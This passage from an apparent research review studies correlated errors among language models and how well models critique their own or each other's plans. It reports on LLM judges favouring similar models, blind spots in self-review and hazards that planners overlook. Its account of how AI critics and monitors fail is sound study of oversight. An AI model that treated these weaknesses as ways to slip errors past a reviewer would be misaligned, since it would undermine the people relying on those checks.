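The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability that the two models give the same answer to a question. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities they assign to option o, it is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o) over the options, averaged over questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

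c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right answer and k is the number of options on a question. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a CAPA of 1 means that they always agree.

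An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Models A and B answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 70 right. Both are right on 60, only A on 10, and only B on 10. Both are wrong on the other 20, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | If the models were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, out of questions both got wrong | 12/20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
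| Same wrong answer, out of questions A got wrong | 12/30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Same wrong answer, out of questions either got wrong | 12/40 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| CAPA | (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) | 0.42 | 0 |

The second row is the most useful for someone who wants B to check A's work, since it gives the share of A's errors that B would also make. The same-wrong-answer rate leaves out the ten questions that A got wrong and B got right, where B is most likely to help.

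### What comparisons of many models found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The average same-wrong-answer rate was 0.42 on Hugging Face and 0.60 on HELM, while random choice among the wrong options would give 0.13 and 0.33 respectively. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

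Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs had the most errors in common. A shared developer added 0.066 to the rate on Hugging Face and 0.022 on HELM. A shared base architecture, which only Hugging Face recorded, added 0.076. The rate was also higher for more accurate models, even when their developers differed. On HELM, the regression predicts a rate of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy and 0.74 for two that are each one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face, the same change in accuracy raises the rate only from 0.40 to 0.45, which is less than the effect of a shared developer or architecture.

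Models from different developers do not always make independent errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Goel and colleagues also found more overlap between more capable models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. The average rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

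A more recent study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), covers 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou count how often two models give the same wrong answer out of all cases where at least one is wrong. They correct for chance agreement, allowing for some wrong options being more tempting than others. They estimate this for each question from how often the other 36 models, when wrong, choose the same option. Pairs of models averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 means independence. Some of that excess may reflect question difficulty, because the correction assumes that two models get questions wrong independently.

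Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would share fewer errors. They measured the similarity of the models' replies to open-ended prompts by compressing them with a standard algorithm, which shortens two texts more when they share patterns. The excess of shared errors over chance was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar replies by this measure and still 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Similarity of meaning did not predict shared errors in the same way.

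Models from the same family do not always make more similar errors. In the study of numerical estimates, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, and the correlation was not distinguishably higher within families. By the formula above, 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for 30 samples from one model.

Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Among the models that missed a question, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but majority voting does not identify which one.

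### Why one study found little overlap

A finding by Tan and colleagues seems to contradict these results. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They conclude that such errors are mostly specific to one model.

The two sets of findings use different denominators. Tan and colleagues divide by all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues exclude such questions. Llama is also five times the size of Qwen and may well answer more of the questions correctly.

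Tan and colleagues also define a shared error much more strictly than Kim and colleagues, who compare one recorded answer from each model. Tan and colleagues require Llama to give the same wrong answer at temperature zero and in all 15 samples. A model that gives a certain wrong answer 90% of the time would give it in all 15 independent samples only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵).

These differences are enough to reconcile the figures. Suppose Qwen makes 100 self-consistent errors. Llama gets 50 of those questions wrong, and on 20 of the 50 it usually gives the same wrong answer as Qwen. If it gives that answer in every sample on 10 of the 20, the result is 10%. The same-wrong-answer rate in this example is about 0.40, close to the average on Hugging Face. The 9.6% therefore does not mean that Llama would catch the other 90% of Qwen's errors.

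How often wrong answers match also depends on the answer format. A multiple-choice question gives both models the same short list of wrong answers, while a trivia question allows any name or date. In Althoubi's results, a single model's wrong answers also matched each other far more often on multiple-choice questions than on AIME. The number of options doesn't fully explain this difference, because the rates on MMLU-Pro and GPQA were similar even though most MMLU-Pro questions have more options, which makes random guesses less likely to match.

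Formal specifications are closer to plans, because the model has to write them from scratch. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned programming tasks into logical statements that a program could compare for meaning. When two specifications from the same model were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in about 25% of pairs on one benchmark and 10% on another. Writing the two specifications in different formal languages reduced these rates to 22% and 6%.

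Rates from multiple-choice tests therefore probably overstate how often two wrong plans are identical. But plans can fail for the same reason without being identical. Two runs might both treat the live database as a test copy and then arrange the remaining steps differently. A comparison of whole plans would count these as different errors, even though neither run would detect the false assumption that causes the damage.

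### Flawed questions and tempting options

Some shared "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Ding likewise found a question whose key lists B, but gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D.

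Flawed questions cannot explain most of the overlap. Every pair of models in Bradley's data had at least 994 errors on the same questions, and seven flawed questions hardly affect a count of that size. All 37 models failed on 160 questions. On those, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about the level expected by chance to all of them. Flawed questions on which fewer models agree could add more overlap, but the study of numerical estimates suggests that the effect is modest. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing them changed the average error the models shared by only 5.3%.

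Flawed keys do affect comparisons between strong models more. Suppose that 3% of a test's keys are wrong and that good models give the true answer to those questions. Those questions account for three of the 60 errors per 100 questions of a weak model that scores 40%, but three of the ten errors of a model that scores 90%. Two strong models would then appear to share more errors even if they shared no more misconceptions. This may explain part of the rise with accuracy that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, though neither study measures how much.

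Tempting wrong options have a similar effect. CAPA's expected agreement assumes that a model that is wrong chooses evenly among the wrong options. If one option reflects a common miscalculation, models that make it will look similar even if they have little else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and so attract more accurate models. For a user who wants an independent critic, a shared mistake is a real problem whatever its cause, unless it comes from the test's list of options and would not arise in ordinary work, in which case it is a measurement error.

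The position of an answer option can also matter. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1-mini's majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The model's majority choice had the same content under every order on only 35% of the questions. Ku found that shuffling had no meaningful effect on reasoning models taking the law school test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, but it came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference may therefore explain some agreement among small or older models, but it is a weaker explanation for agreement among the strongest models.

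### From a shared wrong answer to a failed critique

When a critic would give the same wrong answer as the proposer, how likely it is to accept that answer depends on how it checks. If it solves the problem itself and compares the results, it will accept any wrong answer they share, and it will also reject a right answer whenever its own is wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of critic by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct, and it often overrated models from its own developer most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

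A critic that reads an answer can do better or worse than this. Goel and colleagues tested real judgments on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models then decided whether each free-text answer was right, without seeing the answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

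All nine judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves. Similar models also tend to be more accurate, which could explain the result. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for every judge. It was generally weaker for the larger judges.

The share of answers accepted includes both right and wrong ones, so a judge could favour similar models by rejecting fewer of their right answers. In one of the paper's examples, though, the judge appears to have accepted many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which got only 41% of the multiple-choice questions right. If the smaller model's free-text answers were no more accurate, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong ones, or 51%. The same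 judge accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy was 51%. By the same calculation, it accepted at least 33% of Llama's wrong answers. Because these figures are minimums, they do not prove that the judge was more lenient with its own family, but they show that a judge can accept many wrong answers. Goel and colleagues also caution that they have not shown similarity to be the cause.

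Tan and colleagues tested more directly how well models judge their own errors. They showed four models a question with the model's own answer, without the reasoning behind it, and asked whether the answer was true. This is a minimal form of fresh-context review. They scored each verdict by the probability the model gave to "true". For errors that varied between samples, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85. For self-consistent errors, it was lower for every model on both sets of questions, between 0.53 and 0.75. The models were therefore worst at judging the errors they repeated most reliably as proposers, although in most cases still better than guessing.

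Another model's internal states contained some of the missing information. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect errors from the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer, then added the activity of a second model reading the same answer. This improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every combination they tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the second model's size mattered more than its family. The AUROC was 0.825 with no second model, 0.836 with a small Qwen, 0.845 with a small Llama, 0.869 with a large Qwen and 0.879 with a large Llama. The classifier reads internal activity directly, so a model might still fail to use this information when a user asks for its opinion of an answer.

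Different critics can also make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judged which of two replies was better on the RewardBench benchmark. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Six leading judges together provided less evidence than two independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were also less accurate.

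## Self-critique of plans that can be checked exactly

Formal planning tasks give more direct evidence on self-critique than recorded benchmark answers do, because a model critiques an actual plan and a program checks whether its verdict is right. Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A task has an initial state, which lists the facts that hold at the start, and a goal, which lists the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

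Let s₀ be the initial state and a₁, …, a_T the plan. Each action produces a new state

s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t),

where γ applies the action's effects and is undefined if one of its preconditions fails. The plan is valid if every step is defined and s_T satisfies the goal. VAL, a program that many planning researchers use, checks this by working through the actions in order. It is a sound verifier, which means that it accepts a plan only if the plan is valid.

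In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a robot hand moves one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is not clear; the hand is empty |
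| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear |

Suppose block A sits on B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The proposer overlooks A and plans to pick up B, then stack it on C.

A critic that works from the same picture may conclude that the hand can move B onto C and reach the goal, because B is on the table, the hand is empty and C has nothing on it. These facts are true, but the critic accepts the plan without checking whether B is clear.

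Another critic writes out the state before judging the first action: A is on B, B and C are on the table, A and C are clear, and the hand is empty. It then checks the preconditions for picking up B. B is on the table and the hand is empty, but B is not on the list of clear blocks, so the critic rejects the plan. The other critic had the same facts but did not use the fact that B was not clear. A correct plan is to unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, and stack B on C.

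### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) at Arizona State University ran an early test of self-critique in planning, reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* They tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems written in ordinary English. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether the plan was valid and described any errors it found. The feedback went into the next attempt, and the loop ended when the critic accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers also ran the loop with the plan validator VAL as the critic.

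| Critic | Correct final plans, of 100 | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 3.48 |
| VAL | 88 | 4.18 |

GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 final plans that were right, but also 38 of the 45 that were wrong. A user who relied on its verdicts would have received 92 approved plans, 41% of them wrong.

The figure of 38 out of 45 understates GPT-4's ability to spot errors because it covers only the last plan for each problem, and the loop stops as soon as the critic accepts one. At 3.48 rounds per problem, GPT-4 must have rejected about 248 earlier plans. If all of those were wrong, it accepted only 38 of about 293 wrong plans, or 13%. The true rate is higher if some of the rejected plans were right.

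A loop of this kind turns a modest error rate per round into a large one overall, because it ends at the first false acceptance. Suppose the proposer never finds a valid plan and the critic has an independent 13% chance of accepting each wrong one. The critic will then approve a wrong plan within 15 rounds 88% of the time. The user therefore receives plans with errors that the critic is bad at noticing.

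Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the detail in VAL's feedback to the proposer, using 50 problems. The proposer solved 74% when the feedback indicated only that a plan was wrong, and 86% when it also included either the first error or every error. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 40 to 55 with GPT-4 as critic may be partly due to the extra attempts rather than the critiques.

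### False rejections and resampling

Members of the same group then tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld and three other tasks in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action.

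The loop again ran for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in a separate query. An accepted answer was final. Otherwise, the researchers added the critique to a prompt containing all previous attempts and critiques, and GPT-4 tried again.

They also tried resampling, which uses no critique. GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until a sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

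| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound verifier that reports the first error | Resampling, up to 15 attempts | Resampling, up to 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues describe a collapse in performance under self-critique, which is accurate for graph colouring, where the score fell from 16 to 2. The other two declines were only two and four problems out of 100, which could be chance, and performance on Blocksworld improved.

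The collapse in graph colouring came from false rejections. The researchers measured GPT-4's verdicts separately on larger sets of right and wrong answers.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection in turn, yet GPT-4 accepted just 5 of 118 correct colourings, along with 25 of 382 incorrect ones. Its acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its critiques mentioned connections that did not exist. When it rejected a correct answer, the proposer had to produce another, often a worse one, until it reached the limit on rounds. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

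In these failures, the critic rejected the proposer's correct solutions rather than sharing its mistakes, so they are not correlated blind spots. The final score alone cannot distinguish the two problems, which need different remedies. For example, a second vote for rejection could help in Blocksworld but would make graph colouring results worse.

Resampling without feedback kept most of the benefit of a sound verifier. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts did about as well as 15 attempts with feedback. In Blocksworld, fresh attempts solved 28 percentage points more problems than a single attempt, compared with 47 points more with feedback. GPT-4 therefore helped mainly by producing varied guesses, from which the verifier picked a correct one. Without a verifier, the extra guesses helped little. Self-consistency over 15 samples solved 42% of the Blocksworld problems,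 compared with 40% for one attempt.

### A critique that tracks the state

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (December 2025). Their experiments used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro.

1. The model receives the rules of the domain, usually with 16 solved examples, and writes a plan.
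2. A new prompt gives the same model the rules, the problem and the plan. For each action, the model must look up the preconditions, check whether they hold, apply the action and write the resulting state. It ends with a verdict that the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.
3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops. Otherwise the plan and critique go into the next planning prompt, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

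VAL scores the final plan but gives the model no feedback. In the paper's "oracle" comparison, VAL's verdict replaces the model's own, which shows how well the loop would do with a perfect critic. The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved.

| Task | No critique | Self-critique | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
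| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

Logistics involves moving packages between cities by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot finds its way through rooms with keys. On hard Logistics problems, with up to eight packages, even a perfect critic raises the score only to 38.8%. In most of the remaining failures, the proposer never finds a valid plan. On problems with 3–7 blocks, by contrast, the critic accounts for a 13-point gap. It mostly erred by accepting invalid plans, and very rarely rejected a valid one.

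Taking a majority vote over five critiques raised the score on 3–5 blocks from 85.5% to 89.3%, close to the oracle's 91.5%. On a separate set of 1,000 problems with 3–7 blocks, five votes raised the score from 79.7% to 84.6% and the number of model calls per problem from 6.3 to 14. Two votes did about as well (84.5%). The researchers counted a tie as a rejection, so with two votes a plan passed only if both critiques accepted it. Some of the critic's false acceptances must therefore have been slips that a second critique could catch, rather than a fixed blind spot.

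The critique behind the figures for 3–5 blocks arguably had some outside help. Its prompt included eight worked examples, and the researchers kept only examples whose verdicts agreed with a validator. But the examples seem to have made little difference. On the 1,000 problems with 3–7 blocks, the critic scored 79.5% without them and 79.7% with them.

The method also worked with other large models. On Blocksworld problems with 3–5 blocks, GPT-4o's score rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. Prompting a model to track a state through a dozen actions does not give it the ability to do so.

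### Why the two groups disagree

Both groups found that self-critique improved results in Blocksworld, by 15 points for GPT-4 and 36 for Gemini 1.5 Pro on problems of similar size. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of their critique prompt one after another to find out which mattered. Accuracy before any critique was 55% to 56% in every row of their results table.

| Critique prompt | Solved after ten rounds | Model calls per problem |
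|---|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and the three-step instruction for each action | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Three-step instruction without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Only a request to verify each action | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Only a general request to think through the plan | 57.5% | 3.4 |

With the general request, the loop added nothing measurable because the critic accepted plans sooner, including wrong ones, which is also why the number of calls fell. The weights and the proposer's prompt were the same in every row, so Gemini could find many of these faults but did so only when the critic's prompt made it track the state. Removing the rules lowered the score by only about five points, probably because Blocksworld is a common textbook example that the model already knew.

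The researchers also tried the Arizona State group's critique templates on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one solved example for the proposer.

| Form of the problem | No critique | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English, with step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL, with step-by-step reasoning | 39.2% | 65.0% |

Under conditions close to those of the earlier studies, Gemini barely improved either. Formal notation and explicit reasoning together raised its gain from less than one point to 26. This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Neither group ran the stepwise prompt on the original GPT-4, and Bohnet and colleagues did not test graph colouring or the Game of 24, so it is unclear whether their method would have prevented the false rejections on those tasks.

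The states a model writes out can also be wrong, because the model generates them itself. In one critique that Bohnet and colleagues print, Gemini lists a block as both clear and not clear after the sixth step. It also goes through a different sequence of actions from the plan printed for review, and accepts that plan even though one of the plan's steps picks up a covered block. VAL cannot make these mistakes, because it follows the plan's own actions and computes each state from the previous one.

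Later studies with more ordinary critique prompts have found uneven gains. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, tested DeepSeek V3 with five rounds of Self-Refine, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own output. The share of problems solved rose from 10% to 49% on Blocksworld and from 0% to 44% on a simple grid with two rooms. It reached only 1% on a larger maze and stayed at 0% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A vote over five samples, with no critique, solved 45% of problems on the simple grid and 31% on Blocksworld. Extra sampling could therefore explain the whole gain on the grid, but critique seems to have helped further on Blocksworld.

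A broader comparison found no reliable benefit from self-critique. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described 50 planning tasks to four models in English, including the requirements of every action, and checked the results against PDDL files that the models could not see. Some prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, raised success by up to 20 points for some models, but no gain from any strategy, including self-critique, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding a critic also did not help when the models acted step by step. The study had only 40 solvable tasks, so it could easily miss a moderate effect, and at least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is small and old.

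The other ten tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of their runs on those tasks. A critique that goes through a plan action by action may show that the plan fails, but it doesn't specifically lead the model to check whether any plan could succeed.

### Faults that break no stated rule

Models have become far better at planning when a task states all its rules. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Errors on five-block problems are therefore weak evidence about current models. For everyday use, it matters more whether a critic can find faults that the task's rules do not mention.

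A sound verifier cannot find errors in the rules and facts it receives, since it only guarantees that a plan is valid under them. In the database example, suppose the task description lists the live database as a test copy and allows the agent to erase test copies. VAL would accept the plan that destroys the live data.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a kitchen simulation with 77 actions, 262 objects and 100 recipes. In one example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action meets its preconditions, but the salad is contaminated, and no later step can undo that. Lu, Zhang and Zhang built the simulation to study such faults, which they call latent failures, in contrast to immediate failures, which break a precondition. The simulation tracks contamination from one surface to the next and checks for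 latent failures once the plan ends.

None of the six models tested in March 2026 wrote an error-free plan for more than 17% of the recipes. Each model then reviewed and corrected its own draft once.

| Model | Plans with a latent failure, draft | After self-critique | All failures per plan, draft | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 14% | 2.86 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% | 3.70 | 2.16 |
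| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 29% | 2.47 | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 46% | 6.53 | 6.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 42% | 6.54 | 7.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46% | 39% | 6.15 | 5.72 |

Self-critique greatly helped the two strongest reviewers, but the other models gained little, and three of them made more errors overall after the review. GPT-5.4 mostly fixed latent failures that a later step could have corrected, such as a stove left on. It eliminated these, but its irreversible failures fell only from 0.55 to 0.40 per plan. Claude Opus 4.6 cut its irreversible failures from 1.03 to 0.26 per plan.

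These gains are probably larger than a critic would achieve unaided. The review prompt included a checklist covering safe handling of raw meat, washing the vegetables, and turning off the stove and oven at the end, and the simulation checks for almost exactly the same things. The result therefore shows that a strong model can find a hazard in its own plan once someone has named the type of hazard, but not how often it would think of one that nobody had listed.

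Another experiment on GPT-5.4 is relevant to whether the method of Bohnet and colleagues would carry over. Lu and colleagues asked the model to check each action as it wrote the plan, instead of reviewing the plan afterwards. Within this check, they separated tracking the state from looking for hazards.

| Instruction | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.75 | 1.11 |
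| Track the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Look for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking the state, the step responsible for the improvement in Blocksworld, cut immediate failures by 61% but left latent failures unchanged. A model can correctly record that the chicken was on the board and the lettuce is there now, yet fail to flag a problem because no precondition requires a clean board. Part of the improvement with both instructions may come from extra computation, since GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort with both and low effort with neither. But extra reasoning alone would not easily explain why one instruction mainly reduced immediate failures and the other mainly reduced latent ones.

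Simulation feedback during the plan did not reduce latent failures either. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the result of each action, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98. The feedback did not reveal latent failures, and the extra steps the model took to repair other errors created more opportunities for contamination.

The same separation appears in plans for robots. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave 23 models tasks with a danger they had to infer, such as where to put down a knife when a child is nearby. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to reach the goal on only 0.4% of 1,044 tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Among plans that reached the goal, 81.4% of GPT-5's were safe at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 48.2%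 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The study tested only proposers, but it shows that a model can satisfy stated conditions almost perfectly and still regularly overlook unstated ones. A critic with the same weights may well overlook them too.

In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of models that work from household images, the most common failure was ignoring a hazard during a task after correctly identifying it in answer to a direct question. Asking directly about hazards may therefore be more useful than asking for a general review of the plan. But stating the danger in the prompt does not guarantee a safe plan, at least for small models. In *SPOC* (2026), GPT-5 nano complied with safety constraints in 4% of cases when the prompt stated them and in none when it left them implicit. The larger GPT-5 mini complied in 24% of cases when the constraints were stated.

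## The same mistake judged as the model's own and as someone else's

A model that ignores a hazard in its own plan may name it when a user asks directly, so some blind spots involve knowledge the model has but does not use. Researchers can look for such cases by showing a model the same mistake twice, once as its own work and once as someone else's. The mistake, the task and the weights stay the same, so a model that reliably corrects the mistake only when it seems to come from someone else has the knowledge to correct it.

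### One error in two places

Chat models read a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model itself, a tool or the developer's standing instructions. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these labels to change the apparent source of an error. One of the easiest items is the question of what 1 + 1 equals, with 3 as the wrong answer. In the internal version, Tsui puts the wrong answer in the model's own reply and lets the model continue from there. In the external version, Tsui puts the same words in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ends its reply without comment in the internal version and corrects the answer to 2 in the external one.

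Tsui defines the blind-spot rate as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. A rate of 0 means that the location of the error makes no difference. A rate of 1 means that the model recovers only from errors in the user's message.

The average rate for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder solutions with mistakes that language models actually made. The table shows the models' average accuracy, including in a third version where Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

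| Items | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, inserted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, genuine mistake | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

That one word reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could already correct most of these errors. Individual models differed widely, though. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, recovered from 42.7% of them, compared with 99.7% when the error was in the user's message.

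The 64.5% does not measure how often a model will pass its own bad plan when asked to review it, because the internal version includes no request for a review. The model has just given an answer and can stop there, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the role label and the position in the conversation change together in this design, and claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. Every item also contains an error, so the benchmark cannot show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

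Tsui also found more direct evidence that the role matters by intervening inside two small models. Tsui took the average difference in internal activity between the two versions and pushed the models along that direction, towards their state when the error comes from a user. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the error in its own reply rose from 2% to 26%, still well below the 65% for errors in the user's message. Pushing in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Adding "Wait" barely moved the models along this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

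Reasoning models, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), had a small or even negative blind spot. The clearest comparison uses Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. When the error was in its own reply, the model averaged 4.5% accuracy with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. Tsui's explanation is that the examples used to train ordinary chat models rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction, while reasoning traces contain many.

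### When the model is asked to check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked for a check in every condition. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's private reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the agent continued without correcting it. In the baseline condition, they then told the agent to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In the other conditions, they first added an exact copy of the claim, presented as a user's message, a tool's reply or an entry in the agent's stored memory. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 30, on which the agent explicitly rejected the claim, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B.

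| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 5 | 13 | 13 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0 | 18 | 1 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 23 | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 12 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 16 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 20 | 22 | 20 | 27 |
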